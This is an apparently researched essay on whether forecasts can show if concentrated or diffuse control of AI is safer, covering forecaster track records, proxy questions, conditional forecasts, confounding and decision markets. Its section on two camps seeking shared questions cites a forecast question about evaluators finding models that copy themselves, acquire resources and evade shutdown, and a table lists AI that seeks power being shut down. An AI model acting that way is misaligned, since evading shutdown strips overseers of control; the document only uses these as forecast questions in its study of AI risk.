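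Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates a different set of forecasts more favorably. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The only large miss was 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test. Forecasters can therefore do fairly well on AI when the date is close and they know the latest results. The worst forecasts Todd cites are mostly about larger jumps or later dates, so they are more relevant to claims about who should control AI in the 2030s.

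### Bots that match professional forecasters

AI systems have recently become strong short-run forecasters. Metaculus runs contests in which AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions as professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, although four of the professionals outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

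The two teams could differ in skill even though their results are statistically tied. For the previous contest, in which professionals led by 1.25 points, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a range of plausible values from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. But other evidence also suggests parity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches the conclusion in its title from a separate set of questions.

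Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says that AI models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that its sample is small. It also cites the professionals' "large margin" over bots in Metaculus contests, but that description no longer fits the 2026 results. Its better point is that all these questions are short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. The 297 questions in the spring contest, for example, all resolved between January and May 2026.

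If short-run accuracy were enough to justify trust on long-run questions, we should now give the best bots' views on who ought to control AI about as much weight as those of professional forecasters. Anyone who finds that absurd must think that something besides short-run accuracy matters, and should judge human forecasters by the same standard.

### Does short-run skill carry over?

One argument for trusting people who forecast well in the short run is that their habits should help over any time span. They look for base rates, consider several explanations and change their minds when the facts change. Hadshar adds that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than experts in a single field. Tetlock's earlier research gives the argument some support, since the forecasters he called hedgehogs, who relied on one big theory, did especially badly on longer-range questions. Another argument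 is that without track records, people tend to trust whoever is most famous or eloquent, and fame and eloquence have little to do with being right.

Critics reply that short-run and long-run questions require different knowledge. A person can do well on many short-run questions by knowing that most things change slowly. The no-change rule was at least as accurate as individual participants in the 2022 tournament, yet it gives human extinction a probability of zero in every year. Nobody would treat its success on 38 questions as evidence that extinction is impossible. A person who does well by assuming slow change deserves more credit than the rule, because people can notice when circumstances change, but that assumption is little help in predicting events without precedent.

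The company leaders in Todd's comparison predicted the speed of AI progress better than most, probably in part because they could see what their own laboratories were about to release. That knowledge doesn't help them judge whether a single AI project would be more likely to stage a coup than ten competing ones, and they have a stake in the answer.

The experts' better results on the four AI questions don't show that their higher estimate of extinction is more accurate, because those results mostly concern how fast AI improves, and the two groups also disagree about what would happen afterward. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was therefore only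 half the experts' median without that assumption. These are medians from small groups, with only about 20 experts, so the size of the remaining gap matters more than the exact figures.

The critics seem to be right about good records. Someone with an excellent record has shown care and good judgment on questions that resolve soon, but may not understand what advanced AI would do in the hands of one government or ten companies. Bad records may be more informative. Someone who is often wrong when 95% sure about next year probably should not be trusted when 95% sure about 2045 either, since the overconfidence may well be a habit.

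### No resolved question about control

None of these records contains a resolved question on whether concentrated or diffuse control is safer. The 38 questions from 2022 were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI progress. Todd compared forecasts of AI's abilities, revenue and economic effects. The Metaculus contests cover events a few months away.

LEAP has come closest, in a survey from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Even a restriction that did count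 would show only that governments can control who gets a model, and people would still disagree about whether it made anyone safer.

The same survey included a question about dictatorship, which advocates of diffuse control fear most. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That forecast is conditional on the speed of AI progress, and the survey had no question about how the chance would depend on whether two developers or ten led the field.

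## Can near-term questions stand in for the distant outcome?

Researchers who want earlier evidence about AI's long-run effects have looked for proxy questions, which resolve soon and should help predict a distant outcome. Doctors similarly use blood pressure to judge the risk of a heart attack years later. They can rely on it because researchers have measured blood pressure in many thousands of people and tracked who later had heart attacks. Nobody can follow thousands of worlds with advanced AI, so researchers have had to ask forecasters how each near-term event would change their predictions about the distant outcome.

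### How much is an answer worth?

A proxy question's value of information is how much a forecaster expects its answer to reduce their uncertainty about the distant outcome. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI disaster by 2100 at 10%. They think a warning event has a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and they would raise their estimate to 20% if it did. If it doesn't happen, they must lower their estimate to (10% − 0.3 × 20%) / 0.7, or about 5.7%, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%.

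Uncertainty here means the log-score penalty a forecaster expects. Someone who correctly gives an event a 10% chance has a 10% chance of a penalty of 2.303 and a 90% chance of a penalty of 0.105, which averages 0.325. This average, called entropy, is highest for a forecast of 50% and zero for a forecast of 0% or 100%.

| Situation | Chance | Estimated risk | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | – | 10% | 0.325 |
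| Warning event happens | 30% | 20% | 0.500 |
| Warning event doesn't happen | 70% | 5.7% | 0.219 |
| Average after the answer | – | 10% | 0.303 |

Average uncertainty falls from 0.325 to 0.303, a drop of 6.7%. Knowing whether the disaster will happen would remove all the uncertainty, so this question provides 6.7% of the maximum possible reduction. If the warning event happens, the forecaster becomes more uncertain, because 20% is closer to an even chance than 10% is. The question is still informative because it reduces uncertainty on average.

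Questions about rare events score poorly even when the event would greatly change the estimate. If a warning event had a 1% chance of happening and would raise the estimate from 10% to 50%, the question would score only 1.6% of the maximum, because the forecaster would almost certainly learn that the event had not happened.

Dividing by the maximum lets us compare people who start with very different estimates, since somebody who says 0.1% has much less uncertainty to lose than somebody who says 10%. But the measure takes each forecaster's beliefs as given, so an irrelevant question can score highly if the forecaster sincerely believes it matters, as an astrologer might about the position of Mars.

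### Questions from 24 interviews

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this measure to look for better questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or related risks and three superforecasters. In about an hour, each person typically traced a path of increasingly strong warning signs toward human extinction from AI by 2100, choosing signs with at least a 10% chance of appearing. A conditional tree diagrams such a path, with a branch for each answer and a new risk estimate at the end of each branch. The team turned the interviews into 75 questions but did not finish writing precise conditions for some of them.

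Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, and later about 20 minutes rating each question on a shortlist. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. A separate group of 11 experts rated parts of the shortlist. The table gives some of the scores, as average percentages of the maximum.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
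|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response is inadequate | 2050 | 6.34% | Not rated |
| Administrative disempowerment (explained below) | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AGI that is demonstrably aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI arms race with no dominant actor | 2030 | 0.26% | 0.37% |
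| AI matches human intelligence (popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative on average as the popular ones. For later questions the ratio was eleven, but that difference could be due to chance. Even the average interview question for 2030 was worth only about 1.2% of the maximum, so its answer would leave almost all of the uncertainty in place.

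The popular questions were also easy to beat. People on forecasting sites mostly choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected these for what they would reveal about extinction. The interview questions had another advantage, because the team drew up the shortlist partly from the same superforecasters' quick ratings. Two questions picked at random from the lower half of the list scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the popular ones, so the gain probably came from filtering as well as from interviewing experts.

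A more practical problem with the best question is that it would give a warning only after a catastrophe, once AI had killed a million people and a panel had judged the world's response inadequate. The experts' more informative questions took longer to resolve. Their questions resolving by 2030 could guide decisions soonest, but were about a tenth as informative as those for 2050 and 2070, worth 0.63% of the maximum on average compared with 5.9%.

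Several questions together could be more informative than one. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four of their top questions. On average, they would raise their estimate of extinction about elevenfold if all four warning events happened and cut it by about 70% if none did. But the group's average estimate had risen from 0.25% to 0.94% between the main survey and this one, mostly because two people had roughly quadrupled theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that news in the intervening months, or the exercise itself, may have changed their minds. The four questions weren't due to resolve until 2030 or 2050, so much of what changes forecasters' estimates may not be covered by any list of proxy questions.

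### Frozen accounts and blocked voters

The superforecasters' second-best question is the closest to the debate about power. The study's name for it is an "administrative disempowerment warning shot." It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems do any of the following in some country:

- Keep at least 1% of the population from a substantial part of their money for a year, or block assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long.
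- Keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.
- Restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.
- Restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months.
- Legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

Superforecasters gave this a 16% chance on average, and experts gave it 37%. Both groups rated the question highest among those for 2030, but the superforecasters' rating came mostly from one person. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which made the answer worth 25% of their maximum. For the other seven, the answer was worth about 0.5% of their maximum on average. Leaving out that one forecaster's rating would shrink the ninefold gain by about a third. With so few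 raters, no two questions had significantly different scores.

The wording also includes events that have little to do with anyone seizing power. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. If faulty automated fraud checks froze accounts on a similar scale for a year, a country could reach the 1% threshold. The expert who suggested the question had also specified that the response would be inadequate, but the final version omitted this condition.

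This question measures whether a harm occurs, not who controls AI. It would resolve yes whether a single state project blocked voters or ten rival companies sold the software to many governments. The raters also judged only how informative it would be about extinction. Someone who mainly fears a lasting dictatorship might find it far more informative, but the study didn't measure that.

The arms-race question comes closer to measuring diffuse control. It resolves yes if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the United States and China each spend heavily on AI, collaborate much less on research and remain close in economic size. The second is that private AI investment reaches 0.5% of world output while the second most valuable technology company is worth at least 70% as much as the first. Both groups put the probability of a yes at a little under 40%, and neither expected to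 learn much from the answer. This is only weak evidence that the number of developers doesn't matter, because a company's market value is a poor guide to whether it has one of the best models.

The mathematics of the score also means that a question can matter a great deal for policy and still score low. In an earlier invented example, a small group had a 6% chance of seizing power if at most two developers were near the frontier and a 2% chance if at least six were. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. Before learning which is true, the forecaster puts the risk at 4%, with an uncertainty of 0.168. Afterward the average uncertainty is 0.163. Learning the number of developers therefore removes only about 3% of the uncertainty, even though the forecaster believes concentration triples the risk. Most of what remains is uncertainty about whether an unlikely event will happen, which knowing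 the number of developers can't remove.

Eight raters are too few to settle any of this. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of public questions that opened that August, lets anyone forecast the chance of extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and how the chance of extinction would change with each indicator. These forecasts could show whether a larger group rates the indicators the same way.

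### Two camps look for a question that would move them

A proxy question could also give people who disagree something to watch together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find such questions in April and May 2023. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

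They disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments fairly well by the end, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the gap.

The participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions and chose the most promising for forecasting. The one that would bring most pairs of a skeptic and a worried participant closer together was about METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The table shows the answers of the pair in the middle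 of the ranking.

| | Skeptic | Worried participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The two will disagree more if testers find these abilities and less if testers find nothing, because the worried participant would then be less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of a finding and report an expected fall of 1.2 points in the 22.7-point gap. They calculate this by applying a 5.35% fall in a log-based measure of disagreement to the original gap. Averaging the two later gaps directly gives a fall of about one point. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain, even with the best shared question they found.

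Other questions would widen the gap between the groups. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would change its estimate a lot if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe. The median skeptic would not change theirs at all, so this question would widen the gap by about 10%. These questions are informative but rather circular, since they replace evidence about AI with the opinions of people who have presumably seen it.

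The groups also disagreed sharply about some events that neither thought important. The worried group gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the skeptics gave 10%. Yet the median person in each group said the answer would not change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. So by their own account, even if one group proves better at predicting regulation, that won't show which was right about the danger. The same was true of whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.

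Near-term questions did so little partly because much of the disagreement is about what happens later. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a wider set of very bad outcomes happening within the next thousand years.

The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. Skeptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behavior, while the worried group gave more weight to theory. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that this difference comes more from the position each group has to defend than from temperament. Skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, but anyone who predicts a break with history needs theory to explain why the future will be different. If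 that is right, a good set of proxy questions should include research milestones as well as disasters.

### Do people change their minds as they expect to?

Value of information depends on forecasters knowing how they would react to news, and the project gives some reasons to doubt that they do. The worried participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. But three of the six who lowered their estimates during the project said they did so because of the growing response from governments and the public.

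Their answers also changed when they had more time to think. One question was about two separate incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In a ten-minute forecast, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if this happened was 37%, up from a starting estimate of 25%. When participants spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%. They may have reasoned that disasters would frighten governments into acting, but individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so the group did not agree on what the incidents would mean.

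Most of the questions remain open until the end of 2030 unless the event happens first, but at least one is almost certainly settled. In 2023 the median worried participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 20%. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the median worried participant expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it did not, and the skeptics expected almost no change. A very surprising result can therefore be nearly useless as a proxy if people on both sides think it has little to do with the danger.

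Researchers can use this event to check whether people reacted as they had predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this for their own questions, by surveying participants again as the answers become known and comparing their new estimates of extinction risk with those in their conditional trees. That would test whether forecasters understand their own opinions, but not whether the warning signs predict extinction.

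### Writing out a bet on concentration

Tetlock, who worked on both projects, has long encouraged rival experts to make reputational bets. Each side says in advance how likely it thinks an event is and how far the result would move it toward the other side's view. This makes it harder for the losing side to claim afterward that the event never mattered.

A bet about AI control needs events to which the two camps assign different probabilities. It's also fairer if the bet tests each camp's main fear. The probabilities below are invented, but they match the dangers each camp stresses.

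| Event between January 1, 2027, and December 31, 2029 | Advocates of concentrated control | Advocates of diffuse control |
|---|---|---|
| An attack by people acting for no government kills at least 100, and two of three named judges find that it depended on an AI model anyone could download | 30% | 10% |
| AI systems run for a government or a single company keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election | 3% | 9% |

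Suppose an observer considers the two camps' sets of forecasts equally likely to be right and the two events independent. If only the attack happens, the observer should give the first camp's forecasts about a 76% chance of being right. If only the blocked election happens, that chance should be 21%. If neither happens, which is the most likely result at about 75%, it should be 45%, leaving the observer almost undecided. On average, the two answers would remove about 6% of the observer's uncertainty about which camp's forecasts to trust, which is close to the value of the best question in the conditional trees study.

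The camps would also have to agree on what losing the bet means. An advocate of diffuse control might accept that an attack using an open model was evidence of one danger, but still think a world without open models would have been worse. For the bet to be useful, the advocate should say beforehand how much losing it would change their overall judgment, for example from 80% to 70% confidence that diffuse control is safer.

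### How short-term measures did in nine long trials

The AI studies can only measure what forecasters believe about their proxies. Economists can sometimes check whether short-term measures predict long-term effects. They use randomized trials, which assign people by chance to receive a program or not, so that later differences between the groups show the program's effect.

The surrogate index, a method economists proposed in 2019, estimates a program's long-term effect before the long-term outcomes can be observed. Researchers take people whose short-term and long-term outcomes are already known and build a model that predicts the long-term outcomes from the short-term ones. They then apply the model to the short-term results of a trial's treatment and control groups. In a trial of a children's program, for example, they could use test scores and health after two years to predict each group's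 average earnings as adults. The difference between the two predictions is the program's estimated effect on earnings.

Economists have tested this method on nine long-running trials in development economics by comparing the predicted long-term effects with the known ones. The method underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever way they built the predictive model. If a program raised incomes by 0.20 standard deviations, an error of that size would make the estimate 0.15.

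Missing surrogates probably explain part of the bias. If a program raises adult incomes partly by improving test scores and partly by introducing people to useful friends, a study that measures only test scores will miss the second effect. Errors in the predictive model may also have pulled estimates toward zero. The bias seemed smaller for simpler programs, though the evidence was only suggestive. It didn't seem to depend on how accurately the model predicted outcomes in the original data, so a good statistical fit doesn't rule it out.

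Short-term measures were still useful, because the estimates based on them had margins of error about half as wide, on average, as those from the long-term results. Suppose the long-term result has a standard error of 0.10. The short-term estimate would then have a standard error of about 0.05 and a bias of about 0.05, for a typical total error of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.07. It could therefore be closer to the truth than the long-term result, despite its bias. This advantage would disappear in a very large trial, because the standard errors would shrink and the bias would not.

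The surrogate index requires past cases in which both the early signs and the final outcome are known, and there are none for advanced AI. Nor is there a randomized experiment comparing concentrated with diffuse control. The trials also left unclear whether the bias grows with the gap between the short-term measures and the outcome, which is the main worry when the gap is decades.

But the reason for the bias probably carries over. Proxy questions include only the causes of harm that someone thought to list and could define precisely. A count of coups and blocked elections will underestimate the harm from concentrated control if that harm builds slowly, by making people afraid to criticize the government. Diffuse control could cause harm through many small failures of coordination, which a count of attacks that kill 100 people would miss. So if these counts stay low for a few years, that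 would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### Measures of AI concentration today

Some proxies for who controls AI are available now. The figures below come from Epoch AI, Akimitsu, and Narayanan and Kapoor, all discussed earlier, and from the conditional trees study.

| Measure | Recent figure | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power owned by five technology companies | 71% at the end of 2025 | Concentration among chip owners |
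| OpenAI's share of the computing power used by five leading developers | 22–33% in December 2025 | Concentration among developers |
| Number of providers that share the use of frontier models | About a dozen in 2026 | Concentration among suppliers |
| One firm's share of the advanced packaging that AI chips need | Close to 90% in 2026 | Concentration in the supply chain |
| Delay that limits on access impose on rivals | A few months at most, by a 2026 estimate | How fast capabilities spread |
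| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% or 37% chance, by forecasts from 2023 | Effects of AI on people's rights |

The first four measures track concentration itself, so a forecaster who predicts "more concentration by 2030" should say which one they mean. The fifth is the closest of these measures to the lag between the best closed and best open models, but the two can differ because a laboratory might catch up quickly and then keep its model private.

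General measures of AI's growth don't show who controls it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of late 2025, the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, but that growth could be split between two companies or twenty. It is more informative to ask when at least three companies with five or fewer employees will each be worth $10 billion, as the same survey did. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2032. Such companies would show that AI can give a few people enormous economic power. But all three might rent their AI from the same developer, which could cut them off, so control could stay concentrated even if wealth spread.

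Questions about the concentration of power are the easiest to resolve, but their answers don't show whether anyone is safer. Questions about harm, such as how many people are kept from voting or killed in attacks, are closer to what people care about. However, measuring the harm doesn't show which arrangement of power caused it. A forecaster therefore needs both kinds of question, and even then something else might have caused both the concentration and the harm.

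## Can conditional forecasts show which arrangement is safer?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Poast thinks good theories of world politics make predictions of this form, and the studies of proxy questions used conditional forecasts to rank warning signs. Forecasters could also use them to compare arrangements of AI power, by estimating the chance of catastrophe if control is concentrated and the chance if it is diffuse. The arrangement with the lower chance would seem safer.

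But each conditional forecast covers only the worlds in which its arrangement comes about, and those worlds may differ in other ways. Even perfectly accurate conditional forecasts can therefore make the more dangerous arrangement look safer. Anyone deciding whether to concentrate control needs a causal forecast, which predicts the difference an action would make.

### Catastrophe given concentration, or because of it

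Suppose there is a 40% chance of a severe international crisis over AI (all the numbers in this example are invented). Governments tend to take charge in emergencies, so control becomes concentrated in 75% of crises but in 12.5% of calm periods. In a crisis, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if control is concentrated and 30% if it is diffuse. In calm periods, the risks are 2% and 4%. The table shows what would happen in 2,000 such worlds.

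| Situation | Worlds | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, concentrated control | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Crisis, diffuse control | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Calm, concentrated control | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Calm, diffuse control | 1,050 | 42 | 4% |
| All worlds with concentrated control | 750 | 123 | 16.4% |
| All worlds with diffuse control | 1,250 | 102 | 8.2% |

Concentrated control is safer whether or not there is a crisis. Yet a forecaster who knew all these figures would correctly put the risk at 16.4% if control is concentrated and 8.2% if it is diffuse. Concentration looks twice as dangerous because 80% of the worlds with concentrated control had a crisis, compared with 16% of those with diffuse control.

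The causal effect is the difference in risk between imposing concentrated control on all 2,000 worlds and imposing diffuse control on all of them. With concentrated control, there would be 160 catastrophes in the 800 crises and 24 in the 1,200 calm worlds, a risk of 9.2%. With diffuse control, there would be 240 in the crises and 48 in the calm worlds, a risk of 14.4%. Concentrating control therefore cuts the risk by about a third, even though the conditional forecasts give twice as high a risk under concentrated control as under diffuse control.

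Statisticians call the crisis a confounder because it affects both who gets control and how likely a catastrophe is. They write the conditional forecast as P(catastrophe | concentrated), which is 16.4% here, and the causal one as P(catastrophe | do(concentrated)), which is 9.2%. The "do" means somebody imposes the arrangement whatever the circumstances. The blogger Anders_H made the same point in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with an example in which the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whether someone puts Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush in office. The conditional probabilities still differ, because something else influences both the election and the attack.

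The bias could just as easily make concentrated control look safer. A joint international project needs trust between governments, so it may be more likely to form when the world is already calm. Suppose control becomes concentrated in 75% of calm periods and 12.5% of crises. Suppose also that diffuse control is now safer, with a risk of 20% in a crisis and 2% in a calm period, compared with 30% and 4% for concentrated control. The conditional forecasts would be 6.6% for concentrated control and 14.6% for diffuse control, so concentrated control would look less than half as risky even though it is more dangerous in both conditions.

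Comparing crises with crises and calm with calm solves the problem only if the crisis comes before the concentration of control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a project that seeks a monopoly, in which case concentration would cause the crisis. The table could describe that world too. If concentrating control raised the chance of a crisis from 16% to 80%, the causal risks would be 16.4% with concentration and 8.2% without it, the same as the conditional forecasts, and concentration really would be twice as dangerous. The figures alone can't show whether crises lead to concentration or follow from it, so a forecaster has to say which, and people in the AI debate disagree about this.

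### Only one side of the comparison resolves

A second problem with conditional forecasts is that judges can score only those whose condition comes true. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% under concentrated control and 2% under diffuse control, while another puts it at 10% and 40%. They disagree about which arrangement is safer, but if control becomes concentrated, they get the same score whether or not a catastrophe follows. A forecaster who is sure that control will concentrate can say anything about diffuse control without risking a bad score.

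This matters less when there are many similar cases. Doctors who forecast how patients would do with and without surgery can check both kinds of forecast, because some patients have the surgery and others don't. With AI there may be only one case, and asking more forecasters doesn't help because everyone's forecasts can be scored only for the arrangement that was actually adopted.

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI's economic effects has the same structure. Economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public forecast outcomes such as economic growth and wealth inequality, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. An appendix illustrates the method with two made-up forecasters. The last column gives the overall forecast that each forecaster's other answers imply.

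| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slower | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

If A accepted B's 10% chance of rapid progress and changed nothing else, A's overall forecast would fall to 2.6%, slightly below B's. A and B disagree about overall growth mainly because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Conditional forecasts are good at locating such disagreements, and *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) recommends them for that purpose.

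However, rapid AI progress might not cause all of the six-point gap between A's two growth forecasts, because a strong economy can also speed up AI progress by paying for more research. And if progress turns out to be slow, nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the rapid scenario. The LEAP panel's forecast of democracies becoming authoritarian if AI progresses rapidly calls for the same caution, because some of them might have done so anyway.

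### Markets for advice on decisions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1999 that conditional forecasts can guide decisions if people bet on them. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, he gives the example of moving American troops. Traders could buy one asset that pays $1 if the troops move and another that pays $1 if they move and war follows. If the first costs 30 cents and the second costs 6 cents, the implied chance of war if the troops move is 6/30, or 20%. A similar pair of assets gives the implied chance of war if the troops stay, and the government can compare the two chances.

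Such markets are called decision markets, and Hanson calls government based on them futarchy. They are appealing because people with money at stake have a reason to look for good information, and the price combines what many of them know.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), replies that these prices show what goes along with a decision, not what the decision causes. Suppose traders bet on the chance of nuclear war if Donald Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other, but also that a president who gave this order might be inclined to take other risks. That inclination would raise the price even though the no-fly zone didn't cause it. Similarly, a president who nationalized the AI companies might be unusually willing to abuse power in other ways, and forecasts of dictatorship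 after nationalization would then partly measure the president's character.

Dynomight uses two coins to show that this problem would remain even if the market made the decision and no president's motives were involved. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 on heads. The organizer then flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other one.

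Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on coin B can be worth more because refunds protect its buyers from much of the risk that B always lands tails. Somebody may find out what kind of coin B is before the market closes. If it always lands heads, the buyers will win, and if it always lands tails, the contract's price will collapse and they will get their money back.

Bolton Bailey, a reader of the blog, tried this with real traders and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) that traders had bid coin B far above coin A, but that the prices were right by the close. Dynomight then proposed a version in which the problem lasts until the decision. Each day, the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing immediately, and the organizer has a 1 in 30 chance of revealing the truth about coin B.

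The market is equally likely to close before or after the truth about coin B comes out. If it closes before, the organizer flips coin B. If it closes after, the organizer flips coin B only if it always lands heads. A bet on coin B therefore goes ahead with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795 and wins with probability 0.59, so its fair price is 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. That is higher than coin A's 60 cents, so half the time the organizer will flip coin B, the worse coin, without knowing whether it always lands heads. The mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but coin B would still have the higher price as long as its chance of heads was above about 43%.

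### Hanson's reply and a harder objection

Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in both versions. He says the bias, which he calls decision selection bias, appears when new information arrives after traders set prices but before the decision. To avoid this, he advises the people making the decision to trade in the market or reveal what they know, and to decide at an announced time using the prices from just before it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer waiting as a third option at every step.

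In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson calls the problem rare. His evidence is a set of diagrams about an imaginary company deciding whether to fire its chief executive. In the worst case, following the market leads to the wrong decision, but the problem mostly disappears when he varies the relationship between the company's value with the executive and its value without. The diagrams show that the bias doesn't always change the ranking of the options, but not how often real decisions resemble the bad cases.

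A critic in the comments on Dynomight's post defended the markets differently. If an option is unlikely to win, traders can safely overpay for it because they expect a refund. Cutting off a patient's left leg is a bad treatment for most cancers, but someone might buy contracts on it in case a scan shows that it would work. Once the price rises far enough to make amputation likely, traders who think it would fail have a reason to sell. On this view, the prices of unlikely options are unreliable, but the market may still pick the best option. The second coin experiment shows that the market can fail to pick the best option when information might arrive before the decision.

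*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later critique, argues that a market can create the bias by itself. Suppose a government lets the market decide whether to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull. The statue would slightly harm the economy. But traders might expect the market to approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, so they would predict higher welfare if it was approved, and the market would approve it. A bailout might help, but its approval would suggest that a crisis was coming, so traders would predict lower welfare if it was approved, and the market would reject it.

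The statue argument requires traders to learn something about the economy from the market's decision. If the price already reflects everything they know when the decision is made, as Hanson recommends, they learn nothing from it. The critique responds that markets are most useful when knowledge is scattered, which is also when traders can learn most from each other's bids. This is plausible, but there is little evidence from practice. The critique cites markets at Ford on which car features customers would like, where features with low and middling prices did worse than traders expected. Ford never showed some of those features to customers and may have canceled the bets on them, so something other than the bias the statue argument describes could explain the result.

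The dispute about well-run markets matters less for AI, because even by Hanson's account, a survey or market on AI control would give biased estimates of what concentrating that control would do. Hanson warns against letting news arrive between the forecast and the decision, and a forecast made today about control in 2030 leaves years for that to happen. The officials who decide will also have secret information about rivals and threats.

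People also have little reason to trade. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, listed important questions in January 2026, including whether selling American chips to China would help it win the AI race. It noted that such questions can be long-range, conditional or hard to resolve, while traders can make money on sports.

### Why honest forecasts need some chance

Even if the forecasts are only advice, people may have a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market forecast is that A has a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert, who earns money by improving the forecasts, thinks the chances are 70% and 80%.

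An honest expert earns nothing, because the manager hires B and nobody can score the forecast for A. If the expert instead pretends that B has only a 69% chance, the manager hires A. Judges then score the improved forecast for A and never check the lie about B. The improvement changes the expected Brier score by (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 in the expert's favor.

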